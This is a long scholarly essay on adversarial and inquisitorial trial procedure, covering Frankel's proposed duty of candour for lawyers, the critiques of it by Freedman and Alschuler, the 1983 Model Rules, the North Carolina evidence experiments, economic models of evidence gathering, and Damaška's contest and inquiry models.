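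Frankel himself doubted parts of the plan. He wondered whether the privilege should survive in its existing form, since changing it might only leave clients "stuck with the truth". But he said he had not worked this out and that the implications might be unacceptable. He didn't know why a client should pay for a lawyer with divided loyalties, or whether a lawyer who had to judge the client's honesty would still fight hard. He worried about what would happen to the lawyer who shields one person against the state, and conceded that a simple preference for truth might conflict with the deeper ideal of putting individual freedom and dignity above efficient government. If he had to choose between truth and liberty, he would choose liberty, but he thought the profession could probably keep its independence at "a lesser price in trickery and obfuscation".

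### Whose duty is it to disclose?

A 1975 issue of the University of Pennsylvania Law Review printed Frankel's lecture, replies by two law professors, and an article by Damaška on partisan evidence. H. Richard Uviller replied with *Advocate, the Truth, and Judicial Hackles*, and the legal ethicist Monroe Freedman with *Judge Frankel's Search for Truth*. Freedman thought the proposals were radical and wrong, and he was still arguing with Frankel more than twenty years later.

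Alschuler (1982), a more sympathetic critic, agreed that courts value truth too little but thought Frankel had put the duty on the wrong person. In *The Search for Truth Continued, the Privilege Retained*, Alschuler was responding to a later lecture in which Frankel had gone further. Frankel now wanted lawyers in civil litigation to disclose all important evidence favourable to the other side, and he no longer made an exception for what their clients had told them.

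Alschuler replied that a lawyer as loyal to the opponent and the public as to the client would in effect be another judge. People in legal trouble already face plenty of officials. They need somebody who understands the system and is on their side, and they are more likely to think the system fair if they have one. His argument did not depend on evidence about how clients behave, so he would keep the privilege even if most clients would tell their lawyers the truth without it.

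Alschuler did want more disclosure. The Houston lawyer Percy Foreman had once told him about spending as much as five weeks in a trial knowing that he would lose if the other side had a certain piece of evidence, and would win if it didn't. Alschuler thought that in a civil case Foreman's client should perhaps have had to hand over the evidence, since a litigant can do so without betraying anyone's confidence. If the client refused, Alschuler thought, the lawyer should withdraw but not report the client.

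Alschuler admitted that under this plan the client can hire a second lawyer and tell that lawyer less. The court may then never see the evidence. He accepted this loss to preserve the principle that declining to help a client differs from actively harming him.

His doubts about enforcement apply to both plans. Friends in corporate litigation told him that lawyers and clients often ignored the disclosure duties they already had. He thought a broader duty that relied on people to report against themselves would put honest litigants at a disadvantage, and he compared it to Prohibition. Frankel's plan exempted negotiations before a lawsuit began. Alschuler thought it incoherent to let lawyers bluff an opponent into settling, but require a full confession if the opponent held out until a lawsuit began the next day.

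Alschuler, following a suggestion in Pizzi (1981), *Judge Frankel and the Adversary System*, proposed giving judges more responsibility for finding the truth. Before the trial, each side would send the judge a list of the witnesses it thought the court should hear, with a summary of what each would say. The judge would decide the order of the witnesses and question them first, and the lawyers would then probe the details. This partly answers Frankel's objection to uninformed judges, but the lists would include the bus passenger only if one side chose to name her.

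### What the 1983 rules kept

During these years, a commission of the American Bar Association was rewriting the profession's ethical code. According to Alschuler, Frankel's views substantially influenced its proposals. But the Model Rules of Professional Conduct that the association adopted in 1983 omitted most of what Frankel had asked for. Each state decides whether to adopt these rules, and most have done so in some form.

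Under Rule 3.3, lawyers may not lie to a court or offer evidence they know to be false. If they learn that important evidence they offered was false, they must take reasonable steps to correct it, even if this means revealing a confidence. This covers part of Frankel's provision on untrue statements, but the rule imposes no general duty to report a damaging witness or to bring out the whole truth in questioning. It also depends on what lawyers actually know, so those who avoid finding out still have some protection.

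Rule 3.3(d) comes much closer to Frankel's proposal. It applies when a lawyer appears before a judge without the other side present, for example to seek an emergency order freezing a bank account before the owner can move the money. The lawyer must tell the judge all the facts he knows that matter to the decision, including those that hurt his client.

This exception rests on adversarial logic. A lawyer may normally keep quiet about adverse facts because the opponent is there to find and present them, and without an opponent that excuse disappears. Frankel complained that it is often a poor excuse even when there is an opponent. The pedestrian's lawyer may sit through the whole trial without ever having heard of the bus passenger. Under the Model Rules, then, the presence of an opponent substitutes for candour, and how well it does so depends on what the opponent can discover and afford.

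Haines (1990), a law student, took up Frankel's proposal again in *Restraining the Overly Zealous Advocate*. Haines thought the problems had become more evident since Frankel's lecture and wanted judges to clarify and enforce the limits on advocates' zeal.

### Freedman's defence from rights

Freedman believed that partisan trials were accurate, but his fuller answer does not depend on that. In *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System*, Freedman (1998) argued that the adversary system in American law is a set of rights, not only a technique for deciding disputes. They include the right to a lawyer, to a jury, to confront hostile witnesses and to make the government prove guilt without forcing the defendant to help. These rights express respect for the individual, guilty or innocent, so on this view a procedure could be worse even if it uncovered more facts.

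To show the alternative, he described the trial of Jiang Qing, Mao Zedong's widow, in China. She had wanted a lawyer who would say she was innocent, but Ma Rongjie, who represented her, said this was impossible. He and his colleagues investigated nothing, cross-examined nobody and did not meet their clients, because the police and prosecutors had worked on the case for a long time and had thrown away the evidence that "wasn't true". The example is chilling, but Frankel's draft would have left lawyers free to investigate, cross-examine and argue for acquittal. The trial was also a poor way to establish the facts, since nobody tested the prosecution's evidence.

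Freedman also borrowed an argument from the writer Jethro Lieberman. Most people who stand trial in America are guilty, and Lieberman counted this as a strength of the system. Prosecutors who expect a fierce defence hesitate to charge people they know to be innocent, so the innocent are mostly spared a trial. The idea is plausible, but Freedman conceded that the benefit is hard to observe, because we never see the people a prosecutor would have liked to charge. A high standard of proof might produce the same caution without the tactics that troubled Frankel.

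The Constitution never mentions an adversary system, as Haines notes, but the U.S. Supreme Court has come close to reading one into it for criminal cases. In 1975 the justices wrote that the Constitution protected "the traditions of the adversary factfinding process", and in 1984 that the right to a lawyer means a right to require the prosecution's case to "survive the crucible of meaningful adversarial testing". Haines finds the argument for a constitutional requirement strong in outline but says the details of the required system remain unclear, and a duty to name the bus passenger concerns one of those details.

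For civil cases, Freedman relied partly on the right to a jury and partly on decisions that treat going to court as petitioning the government, which the First Amendment protects. The Supreme Court has extended that protection to ordinary injury claims, and even to a restaurant owner's suit against a waitress, filed after he threatened to get even with the people picketing his business. These cases establish a right to bring a claim and to have a lawyer's help, but it is hard to see how they establish a right to conceal evidence once the case is under way.

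He also argued that lawyers help keep the peace rather than provoke fights. They give people who already have a grievance a better option than fighting, he said, as the courts did during the racial conflicts of the 1960s. In Japan, where lawyers were scarce, accident victims reportedly hired gangsters to collect their damages. This is a good reason to have courts and enough lawyers, but it doesn't show how candid the lawyers should be.

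Freedman also defended adversarial trials as accurate. He argued that judges in inquisitorial systems start from the police's theory of the case because they rely on a file compiled largely by the police. He cited Boštjan Zupančič, who had worked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana and found it impossible to presume innocence after opening a file that contained only a police report and the prosecutor's request to investigate. This is one man's experience in Yugoslavia, but it fits Fuller and Randall's 1958 warning about the tendency to judge too early.

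Frankel had pointed out that historians and doctors do not search for facts by setting partisans against each other. Freedman replied that scientists love to prove their colleagues wrong, and that historians should weigh the accounts of people with opposing views. Both points are fair, but a scientist who attacks a rival's theory has no professional licence to hide her own contrary results, and Frankel wanted to take a similar licence away from lawyers.

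### What three protections cost

The attorney–client privilege, the right to silence and the exclusion of unlawfully obtained evidence affect accuracy in different ways, though lawyers on both sides of this debate tend to talk about rights in general.

The privilege probably keeps less information from the court than the number of truthful admissions clients make to their lawyers would suggest. If the driver knew that his lawyer would have to report his admission, he might never make it, and the court would be no better informed. Alschuler concluded that nobody had proved the privilege to be a serious barrier to truth. Frankel thought this view was insulting to clients, and added that even if courts learned nothing more, lawyers would at least stop being accomplices. Neither man had any data on what clients would do.

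The argument is much weaker when the client has already spoken. Frankel, in *Some Comments on Our Constitutionalized Adversary System by Monroe H. Freedman* (1999), recalled asking about a client who confides that he committed a crime for which someone else is in prison or awaiting execution. Here the lawyer knows of a particular wrongful conviction, and keeping the secret leaves it in place. If lawyers disclosed such confessions, future clients in that position might say nothing, but the prisoner would be no worse off than if the client had confided in a lawyer who kept the secret.

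The right to silence can keep the court from hearing the person who knows most about the crime. Some guilty people are wrongly acquitted because they don't have to answer questions. The right also doesn't protect everyone equally. Frankel remarked that an ignorant suspect may give it up and end up in prison because of what he says, while an experienced criminal knows to keep quiet.

American practice can also keep innocent defendants from testifying, because a defendant who testifies risks having the prosecutor bring up his earlier crimes to discredit him. In his 1975 lecture, Frankel compared this defendant with a European one, who must face questions but may refuse to answer them, and who can tell his story without taking an oath or exposing his record in that way. Frankel wasn't sure which of the two was better off. Some of the loss of information therefore comes from the rules about earlier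 convictions, which a country could change without changing the right to silence.

This right also limits any duty of disclosure in criminal cases. Alschuler asked whether defence lawyers who had to disclose what their clients told them would first have to warn each client that anything he said might be used against him. He also asked whether the client would then need a second lawyer present while he talked to the first.

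Excluding unlawfully obtained evidence most clearly reduces accuracy, since it usually makes a wrongful acquittal more likely. An exception is the robbery described earlier, where the bag was genuine but pointed to the wrong brother, so excluding it would have helped an innocent man. Frankel quoted the judge Walter Schaefer, who complained that criminal courts now spent their time trying the conduct of the police when everybody knew that the defendant was guilty. Schaefer accepted this where it protected something important, but thought that many of the rules had little moral justification. Freedman agreed that the exclusionary rules put other values above truth. He took this as a reason to expect adversarial procedure to be more accurate in civil cases, where such rules ordinarily don't apply.

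A loss of accuracy in one case may also improve accuracy in later ones. Freedman cites the law professor John Mitchell on a town where drug prosecutions rested on the word of a single police officer. After four acquittals, the police began using hidden transmitters and marked money. Elsewhere, juries acquitted because investigators had not looked for fingerprints. The police started looking, and a robbery suspect whom a witness had tentatively identified avoided trial because the prints on the cash drawer were not his. These acquittals came from energetic lawyers and the standard of proof, not from the exclusion of evidence. A few anecdotes can't show how often the police respond in this way, but they suggest that counting errors only in the case at hand may overstate how much a vigorous defence reduces accuracy.

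### Frankel's answer in 1999

Frankel, by then back in private practice, complained that Freedman had mounted "a passionate defense where nobody has undertaken an attack". He said he had never proposed abolishing the adversary system, and that the great constitutional cases Freedman celebrated, such as the one ordering the desegregation of schools, had nothing to do with whether lawyers should obscure the facts of an accident or a robbery.

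Frankel also accused Freedman of misreading him. Freedman had written that Frankel recognised a conflict between his own proposals and constitutional interests in privacy, dignity and autonomy. Frankel reprinted the passage, from his 1980 book *Partisan Justice*, and it supports him. It says that lawyers commonly appeal to such interests when they block the truth, and does not say that his proposals conflict with them. But the passage also says that American courts too often sacrifice truth to values that are "inferior, or even illusory", and Freedman had fairly objected that the book never identifies these values. Without knowing them, it is difficult to tell which rights Frankel would have weakened.

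By 1999 Frankel preferred to discuss particular practices. A well-known law professor had recently said that he never asked his criminal clients whether they did it, and that many defence lawyers worked the same way. Frankel compared this to a doctor who avoids asking where it hurts. He did not believe that such lawyers were indifferent to the answer, since any competent lawyer with an innocent client would learn everything the client knew. He concluded that they don't ask because they already know the client is guilty and want to be able to deny knowing it. The Model Rules had not stopped them, because the prohibitions on false evidence were substantially the same as before.

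Frankel would also have liked to return to three questions Freedman had raised in 1966. Freedman had asked whether a defence lawyer may discredit a witness he knows to be truthful, call a client he knows will lie, or give legal advice that may tempt the client to lie. He had answered yes to all three, and Frankel recalled hearing of proposals from the Chief Justice's chambers to disbar Freedman for it. The professional code had since rejected Freedman's second answer, and he had changed his mind about the third, which left only the question of the truthful witness.

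As an example, Haines quotes the law professor Harry Subin, who once prepared to persuade a jury that a woman had consented to sex, though he knew his client had forced her at gunpoint. Looking back, Subin saw no social value in allowing a lawyer to do this.

Frankel's draft would have forbidden this tactic, since a lawyer who has to bring out the whole truth can't try to make a true account look false. The ban would take away part of the protection that Alschuler thought a client should have, the assurance that telling his lawyer the truth will not hurt him. A rapist's lawyer could still cross-examine the woman in good faith if his client had kept quiet, but not if the client had confessed to him. The ban would not require the client to speak or the lawyer to reveal a confidence, and it has no bearing on unlawful searches.

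## Experiments and models of partisan evidence, 1972 to 2000

Frankel and Freedman disagreed about what partisan lawyers do to the facts, and neither could measure it, but researchers had already begun to try. In the early 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and a graduate student, Allan Lind, all at the University of North Carolina, tested claims lawyers made for adversarial procedure by giving students invented cases. Economists followed with mathematical models, and in 2000 a group of them published a laboratory experiment. All these researchers left out most of what happens in a trial so that they could study whether a fact-finder learns more from two partisans than from a neutral source.

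### The North Carolina experiments

The team's first experiment, *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), tested Fuller's argument that two advocates keep a judge from deciding too early. College students acted as judges in the case of a man who had used force against someone who assaulted him in a tavern. They heard fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting lawful self-defence and half that he had gone too far. To make some of the students expect guilt, the researchers first read them a series of cases in which such conduct had mostly been unlawful. Some students then heard all fifty facts from one presenter, to represent inquisitorial procedure. Others heard a prosecutor and a defence lawyer present half each.

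The number of presenters made no reliable difference to the verdicts of students without the planted expectation. Among students with that expectation, those who heard a single presenter convicted more often. The gap was widest partway through, when those students had heard only the facts against the defendant.

This fits Fuller's prediction, but he was worried about judges who choose their own questions, and these students asked none. Diamond and Zeisel suggested another explanation in *Book Review* (1977), an assessment of the team's collected research. People expect partisans to slant things, so they discount what partisans say, but they may accept a neutral presenter's facts less critically.

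The second experiment, reported in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), studied the lawyers. It gave 104 first-year law students a similar case, in which a man knocked his friend to the floor and the friend stabbed him with a piece of glass. Each student played a lawyer and could buy facts from the experimenter in five rounds, using points they believed would affect their pay. Each further fact cost more, much as later leads in a real investigation take more effort. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

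Half of the students were partisans, told to advance one party's interests and paid partly according to whether they won. The other half were neutral and had to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". The researchers also arranged for 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts a student bought to help that student's side.

Partisan lawyers searched harder than neutral ones only when the facts were going against them. In that position they bought about 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral lawyers. The judge did not receive more information from partisans. Every combination of lawyers passed on between 18 and 20 different facts, with no reliable difference between combinations.

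The balance of the evidence did change. Partisan lawyers passed on almost nothing that hurt their side, while neutral lawyers passed on nearly the same mix they had found. The researchers then paired the students' choices to see what a judge would have received from both lawyers. The table shows the share of evidence that favoured one of the parties.

| Share in the facts found | Two neutral lawyers | A partisan for that party and a neutral lawyer | Two partisans |
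|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 25% | about 33% | about 36% |
| 50% | about 50% | about 60% | about 50% |
| 75% | about 75% | about 88% | about 64% |

Two partisans therefore gave a fair picture of an even case, but made a lopsided case look closer than it was. Unequal effort seems to account for most of this. When two partisans faced each other, the one with the worse facts bought 27.5 on average, of which about seven were useful. The one with the better facts bought 17, of which about thirteen were useful. Seven against thirteen is 35 to 65, almost exactly the balance that the judge would have seen. If both had bought the same number, their selective presentations would have cancelled out and the balance would have stayed at 25 to 75. (The extra effort on the losing side was statistically reliable, but the slackening on the winning side was not.)

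Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this distortion. The first facts found may be unrepresentative by chance. Neutral lawyers pass that error on, whereas partisan lawyers partly correct it because the side that seems to be losing keeps looking for evidence. The researchers also acknowledged that when the first impression is accurate, this extra searching makes the stronger party's case look weaker than it is. The correction is the same in both situations because the procedure cannot distinguish an unlucky defendant from a guilty one. It suits a system meant to convict only on overwhelming evidence, but requiring such evidence reflects a preference about which errors to avoid.

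Diamond and Zeisel doubted that real lawyers would behave like these students, who had only one case to win or lose. When early evidence is bad, a public defender with a hundred clients may look for a good plea bargain and spend the time on a client with a better chance. If so, poor defendants would lose the extra search for evidence when they most need it.

The researchers were puzzled that partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more evidence against their own side than those who faced a neutral lawyer. They suspected that these students had misread some damaging facts as helpful. Diamond and Zeisel thought the students might have been disclosing bad news before the opponent could, as defence lawyers often do with a client's criminal record. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article on the psychology of lawyers, makes the first explanation plausible too. It argues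 that playing a partisan role distorts how people interpret evidence. If so, a lawyer could mislead a court without meaning to.

### "Truth about what?"

Damaška replied to the 1972 experiment in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), which appeared in the same journal issue as Frankel's lecture. He wrote that people had to answer the question "Truth about what?" before they could say which procedure is better at finding the truth.

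His example is a driver charged with manslaughter. The car's speed is a fact about the outside world, and a court's finding about it is true or false. What the driver knew is also a fact, though the court usually has to infer it. Whether he fell below the legal standard of care is a different sort of question, because the answer applies that standard to the facts. The answer can be correct or incorrect within a body of law, but it isn't true in the way that a finding about speed can be. Lawyers present evidence to establish the first two kinds of fact, so a test of how they present it should score findings about those facts.

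In the 1972 experiment, students received fifty statements that they apparently had to take as true, and decided whether the man had used too much force. No witness could be lying or mistaken, so nobody had to investigate the facts. Damaška thought this resembled closing arguments more than the presentation of evidence. The experiment also had no ground truth, so the biased students who convicted may have been right and those who resisted the bias may have been wrong. A procedure that counteracts an expectation of guilt should reduce wrongful convictions, but it could increase total errors if it caused enough wrongful acquittals.

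He also objected that the inquisitorial version had no inquisitor. In both versions, the judges listened to facts already sorted into two opposing sets and did not question witnesses. The researchers had admitted that their version was not a pure model but thought it went a considerable way towards one. For Damaška, the judge's active role was the essence of the procedure, and leaving out that role removed every advantage the procedure might have. Diamond and Zeisel later made a similar complaint about the whole research programme, calling some of its inquisitorial versions parodies. They pointed out that lawyers in Europe also suggest much of the evidence.

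The even split of the facts was another problem. When 25 facts point each way, a slight influence can decide the outcome, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect of bias in ordinary cases. Damaška was prepared to accept the narrower conclusion that in close cases, two opposed summaries of established facts counteract an expectation of guilt better than one summary. That conclusion seems about right.

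He then proposed a better experiment. The researchers would film a staged crime, such as a drunken driver killing someone, and list every fact a careful viewer could observe, to serve as the ground truth. Witnesses would watch the film and later testify, perhaps with a liar planted among them. In some trials, a judge with a short file would question them. In others, lawyers would prepare their own witnesses and cross-examine the other side's before a silent judge. The researchers would bias some of the judges in advance, then compare each judge's findings with the film.

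Finding people with the right skills would be difficult. Americans have little practice at judging a case while also questioning witnesses, and continental lawyers have little practice at cross-examination. Damaška knew of a Croatian court that tried letting the parties question witnesses in the 1960s, after its chief justice came back from America admiring the method. The experiment was poorly prepared and ended in a fiasco.

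Psychologists carried out part of his plan in 1980. Students watched a film of a fight, and each then had an interview with another student playing a partisan or a neutral lawyer. When they testified a week later, those who had talked to a partisan tended to give accounts that favoured that lawyer's side. Damaška had predicted this kind of distortion. A witness tries to meet the interviewer's expectations, fills gaps in memory accordingly, and may later be unable to tell the additions from what he saw. The opponent's cross-examination may not repair it, because the witness now believes the altered version. But the study covered only preparation for trial, so it can't show which full procedure leaves the court better informed.

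Damaška didn't expect even a conclusive experiment to end the argument. He suggested that common-law courts give more weight to the particular circumstances of a case, where facts and values are hard to separate, while continental courts apply more precise rules to a narrower set of facts. If the two kinds of court are trying to establish somewhat different things, the best method for one may not be the best for the other.

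### What the economic models require

The economists asked how much evidence people will gather and reveal when evidence is costly and they care about the result. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, treated fact-finding as a kind of shopping. In Posner's *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (1999), *x* is the amount of evidence, *p*(*x*) the probability of a correct decision, *S* the stakes and *c*(*x*) the cost of the evidence. The net benefit of the search is:

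*p*(*x*) × *S* − *c*(*x*)

The search for evidence should stop when the next piece would cost more than it adds. In one of Posner's examples, the probability of a correct decision after *x* pieces of evidence, *p*(*x*), is *x*/(*x* + 1), and every piece has the same cost, *c*. If the stakes are *S*, the best number of pieces is √(*S*/*c*) − 1. With stakes of 100 and a cost of 1, the court should see nine pieces and will be right 90 per cent of the time. If each piece costs 4, it should stop at four and will be right 80 per cent of the time. So even someone who values accuracy only for its practical benefits would not want as much of it as possible. For Posner, the main benefit of accuracy is deterrence. If courts punished people at random, a criminal would face no more risk than anyone else, and the threat of punishment would give nobody a reason to obey the law.

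Litigants, though, decide how much to search based on what they themselves may win or lose, not on the benefits to society. Stephenson points out in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* that officials' private reasons to gather information may likewise not match the public's interest in having it. Three well-known models concern when partisans will nevertheless give a judge the information she needs.

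Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), assumed that the parties know the truth and can prove it. They may be vague or leave things out, but they can't lie. Suppose a buyer and a seller both know how many bottles in a crate of a hundred arrived broken, and a judge has to set the refund. If only the seller speaks and says "no more than sixty", an astute judge will assume sixty, because a seller who could have proved a lower number would have done so. The seller therefore does best to prove the exact number, and the judge learns the truth from one partisan. This works only if the judge knows what the seller wants and what he can prove.

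A more trusting judge might settle on a middling figure, and then it helps to have an opponent. If her figure is too low, the buyer will prove that more bottles broke, and if it is too high, the seller will prove that fewer did, until she reaches the true number. Competition can thus make up for a judge's lack of sophistication if both parties are fully informed, the proof is available, and the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

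The parties in that model start out knowing everything. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), asked who will search for the evidence. They assumed that an employer can't see how hard investigators work and can reward them only according to the decision that follows. Suppose searching for evidence on one side costs 1 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. A decision-maker changes the status quo if she receives solid evidence for only one side, and keeps it if she receives evidence for both sides or for neither.

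A single investigator who searches both sides and finds evidence on both leaves the status quo in place, as does one who never searches. A bonus for keeping the status quo would therefore reward doing nothing, so the employer has to pay for change. Searching one side produces a change 30 per cent of the time, and searching both produces one 42 per cent of the time. Because the second search adds only 12 percentage points, the bonus must be at least 8.3 to make it worthwhile, and the employer pays 3.5 on average for two searches that together cost 2. An investigator who finds evidence for both sides will also want to hide the evidence for one of them to get the bonus. If a search succeeds more than half the time, the second search lowers the chance of a bonus, and no bonus of this kind can persuade one person to search both sides.

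With two advocates, the employer pays each only if that advocate's side wins. Each wins 21 per cent of the time, by finding something when the other does not, so a bonus of about 4.8 is enough, and the employer pays exactly 2 on average. This is a good explanation of why partisans might gather more evidence for the same money, but it depends on the assumption about pay. A supervisor who can read the file and see that an official never interviewed the alibi witness has another way to make the official work, and some officials take pride in being thorough. Lind and colleagues' neutral students, who had no financial stake in the verdict, bought as many facts as the partisans unless the partisans were losing.

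### Unequal searches and the burden of proof

In both models, the two sides are equally able to find evidence. A hypothetical lawsuit shows what happens when they are not. A tenant claims that she warned her landlord about a leaking boiler before it ruined her belongings. Such claims are true half the time. A dated repair request exists if the claim is true, and only then. The tenant bears the burden of proof, so she loses without the request. If it exists, she finds it with probability *q*.

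False claims always fail, so the court makes a mistake only when the claim is true and the tenant can't find the document. The error rate is:

0.5 × (1 − *q*)

If the tenant has a good lawyer and time to search, so that *q* is 0.8, the court is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If *q* is 0.4, it is wrong in 30 per cent, even though the law and the judge are the same. No landlord ever pays by mistake, so every error harms a tenant with a true claim. The overall rate therefore understates the harm to these tenants. When *q* is 0.4, 60 per cent of them lose.

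The judge is ruling as carefully as the evidence allows. Out of a thousand such cases with *q* at 0.4, eight hundred tenants arrive without a document, and only three hundred of them are telling the truth. Ruling against all eight hundred produces three hundred errors, while ruling for all of them would produce five hundred. The burden of proof therefore keeps errors down, but it can't supply the missing evidence. To reduce errors further, a court would have to raise *q*, for instance by making the landlord search his records for the request.

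The burden of proof can also make silence informative, which is the basis of the third model. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Shin compared an arbitrator who investigates with one who relies on reports from two self-interested parties. He found the adversarial procedure strictly better, even if the investigating arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator in that procedure can put the burden of proof on the right party.

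A small change to the boiler case illustrates the idea. Suppose that false claims also leave a document, perhaps a message in which the tenant says the boiler is fine, and that the landlord finds it 90 per cent of the time. The tenant still finds hers 40 per cent of the time. If the tenant bears the burden, and so loses when neither side produces a document, the error rate is still 30 per cent. If the landlord bears it, the rate falls to 5 per cent, because the landlord can nearly always disprove a false claim, so a claim that hasn't been disproved is probably true. If a neutral official replaces them and finds whichever document exists 65 per cent of the time, midway between the two, the official has no reason to favour either side when the search fails, and guessing in those cases gives an error rate of 17.5 per cent.

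The adversarial contest does better than the investigating official if the burden of proof is on the landlord, and much worse if it is on the tenant. A court can get this benefit only if it knows which side is better able to find evidence and is free to put the burden on that side. Civil courts usually put it on whoever sues, who often has less access to the facts. The criminal rule, which puts the burden on the prosecution, fits Shin's reasoning better because the police can normally find more evidence than the accused can, though the usual justification for the rule is the gravity of convicting an innocent person.

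Other work suggests that inequality between the parties can reinforce itself. *Information gatekeepers* (2011) modelled two adversaries who pay for information and tested the model in a laboratory over forty rounds. When one side's costs rose, that side gathered less evidence and the other side gathered more. In the 1973 experiment, where both sides paid the same prices, the side with worse facts searched harder. A litigant may try harder when the facts look bad but still give up when searching is too expensive, which is the problem most poor litigants face. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that adversarial procedure always delivers a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They still thought inquisitorial procedure might be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation, whereas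 under adversarial procedure that spending depends mainly on what each person can afford.

The models also differ in what they assume about the evidence itself:

- *Different samples.* Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, let an adversarial court compare the single most favourable item from each side, while a neutral investigator uses the average of everything found. The parties know more and the investigator is impartial, and neither procedure is better in every case.
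- *Shared sources.* Kim found that when both litigants have access to the same source of information, only one of them will bother to search it. The judge then loses the second search that is supposed to justify having two sides.
- *Faked evidence.* Milgrom, Roberts and Shin ruled out lying. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, allowed parties to misrepresent evidence at a cost, and found that each distorts it less when both testify than when one testifies alone. Competition still helps, but the judge no longer simply receives the truth.
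- *Cross-examination.* Fluet and Lanzi, in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, modelled a party who questions the opponent in order to persuade the court that the opponent is hiding something. Without suitable safeguards, this made decisions worse, contrary to what Wigmore's praise for cross-examination would lead one to expect.

Posner knew that nobody had shown adversarial trials to be especially accurate. He called the American system "neither cheap nor highly accurate" but thought it might be no worse than the realistic alternatives. He argued that Continental procedure at first looks more efficient partly because American trials take place in public, where everyone can see their mistakes. Even if he was right, this doesn't show which system makes more mistakes, because less visible mistakes are harder to count.

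### Right and Wrong in the laboratory

In 2000 Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek published an experiment that met two of Damaška's objections. They knew in advance which party deserved to win, and their inquisitorial judge actually investigated. They called the judge the referee and the parties Mr. Right, who should win, and Mr. Wrong, who should lose. Mr. Wrong knew a hidden fact that would discredit his case. In the adversarial version, the parties controlled the development and presentation of the facts, and the referee did nothing until it was time to decide. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry, and the parties were only witnesses.

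The inquisitorial version was better at revealing the hidden fact and produced more accurate decisions when only Mr. Wrong had any information about that fact. When Mr. Right had a clue to what Mr. Wrong was hiding, the adversarial version did better on both measures. A plausible reason is that a partisan has a strong motive to expose what the other side is hiding, but needs a clue to know better than the referee what to ask.

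This result bears on Frankel's complaint. The pedestrian's lawyer who has never heard of the bus passenger is in the position of Mr. Right without a clue, where adversarial procedure did worse. Rules that make the parties exchange witness lists and documents before trial give him a clue. If the laboratory result carries over to real courts, the accuracy of an adversarial trial depends heavily on rules that limit how much each side can hide, and Frankel's duty of disclosure would have helped such trials work as their defenders say they do.

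Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*, reanalysed the same data, focusing on cases in which the decisive fact never came out. Inquisitorial referees were more accurate in these cases, although Shin's reasoning implies that adversarial referees should do better by drawing the right conclusion from a party's silence. Adversarial referees were also more likely to split the disputed money equally. This fits the prediction of Dewatripont and Tirole's model that advocates push decisions towards the middle, but an equal split is always a mistake when one side is entirely in the right. Because the study reused existing data, it was not an independent replication.

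Later experimenters have mostly asked different questions. In 2008 Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins reported that competition between two expert witnesses led both to tell the truth and helped jurors decide correctly. Their result counts against the view that rival experts only confuse a jury, but it doesn't show how the same jurors would have done with a neutral, court-appointed expert.

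## Damaška's typology and party control of the facts, 1973 to 2018

The experimenters and economists judged a procedure by how well it informed the fact-finder. Mirjan Damaška, who taught law in Zagreb before he moved to the United States in 1971, doubted that courts everywhere place equal importance on establishing the facts. Over twenty-five years he developed an account of procedure that starts from what people think courts and governments are for. If he is right, an American judge can properly let two litigants agree on a doubtful version of events, but a German judge would be neglecting his duty if he accepted the same agreement in a criminal trial.

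### Why common-law courts make conviction harder

Damaška (1973), in *Evidentiary Barriers to Conviction and Two Models of Criminal Procedure*, tested the common belief that English and American rules of evidence obstruct prosecutors more than continental rules do. He put little weight on the conviction rates that seemed to support it, because France and the United States select cases for trial differently. He also remarked that systems with different barriers to conviction can still convict at similar rates. The French courts that tried the gravest crimes acquitted between 5 and 7 per cent of defendants each year from 1967 to 1969. American federal courts convicted only about 70 per cent in the same years, if dismissed cases count as failures to convict.

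Damaška compared the rules for the most elaborate kind of trial in each system. For the common law that was the jury trial, and for the Continent it was the trial of a serious crime before a mixed court, where professional judges and lay people decide together. The common-law prosecutor had more trouble getting evidence admitted, had more to do in presenting it, and faced a jury that was more reluctant to convict than a mixed court. An acquittal is therefore weaker evidence of innocence in America than on the Continent. Damaška thought this helped explain why West Germany and Yugoslavia paid the legal costs of defendants whom their courts acquitted.

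Most American defendants, however, never have such a trial. They plead guilty, and only police and prosecutors look into the facts, informally. Continental courts at that time generally held a trial even if the accused had confessed. In a West German study that Damaška cites, this happened in 42 per cent of cases. He compared the choice between the two systems to one between an orchid once a year and a modest bouquet every day. Over all cases, he thought, continental standards for proving guilt might well be more demanding.

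To explain the difference between the full trials, Damaška reduced adversarial and inquisitorial procedure to two models with different purposes. In the *contest* model, the purpose is to settle the conflict that began with the accusation, so either side can give up a point by agreement. The two sides are equal in theory, and the prosecutor may not question the defendant because using an opponent as a source of evidence would upset that balance.

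In the *inquiry* model, the purpose is to establish whether a crime occurred and whether someone deserves punishment. Officials may question the accused, the prosecutor and the accused cannot stop the inquiry by agreement, and a confession does not end the trial. Damaška lists several reasons why an innocent person might confess, including to protect the real culprit, which was Daniel's reason in the robbery described earlier.

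Damaška concluded that continental criminal procedure is more committed to the truth than adversary procedure. Many comparative lawyers held instead that both systems value truth equally and differ only in how much they value privacy or dignity. He replied that such weights are relative, so a system that gives less weight to the competing values gives more to truth. He added that readers who disliked his conclusion could rephrase it to say that the adversary system is more strongly attached to other important values.

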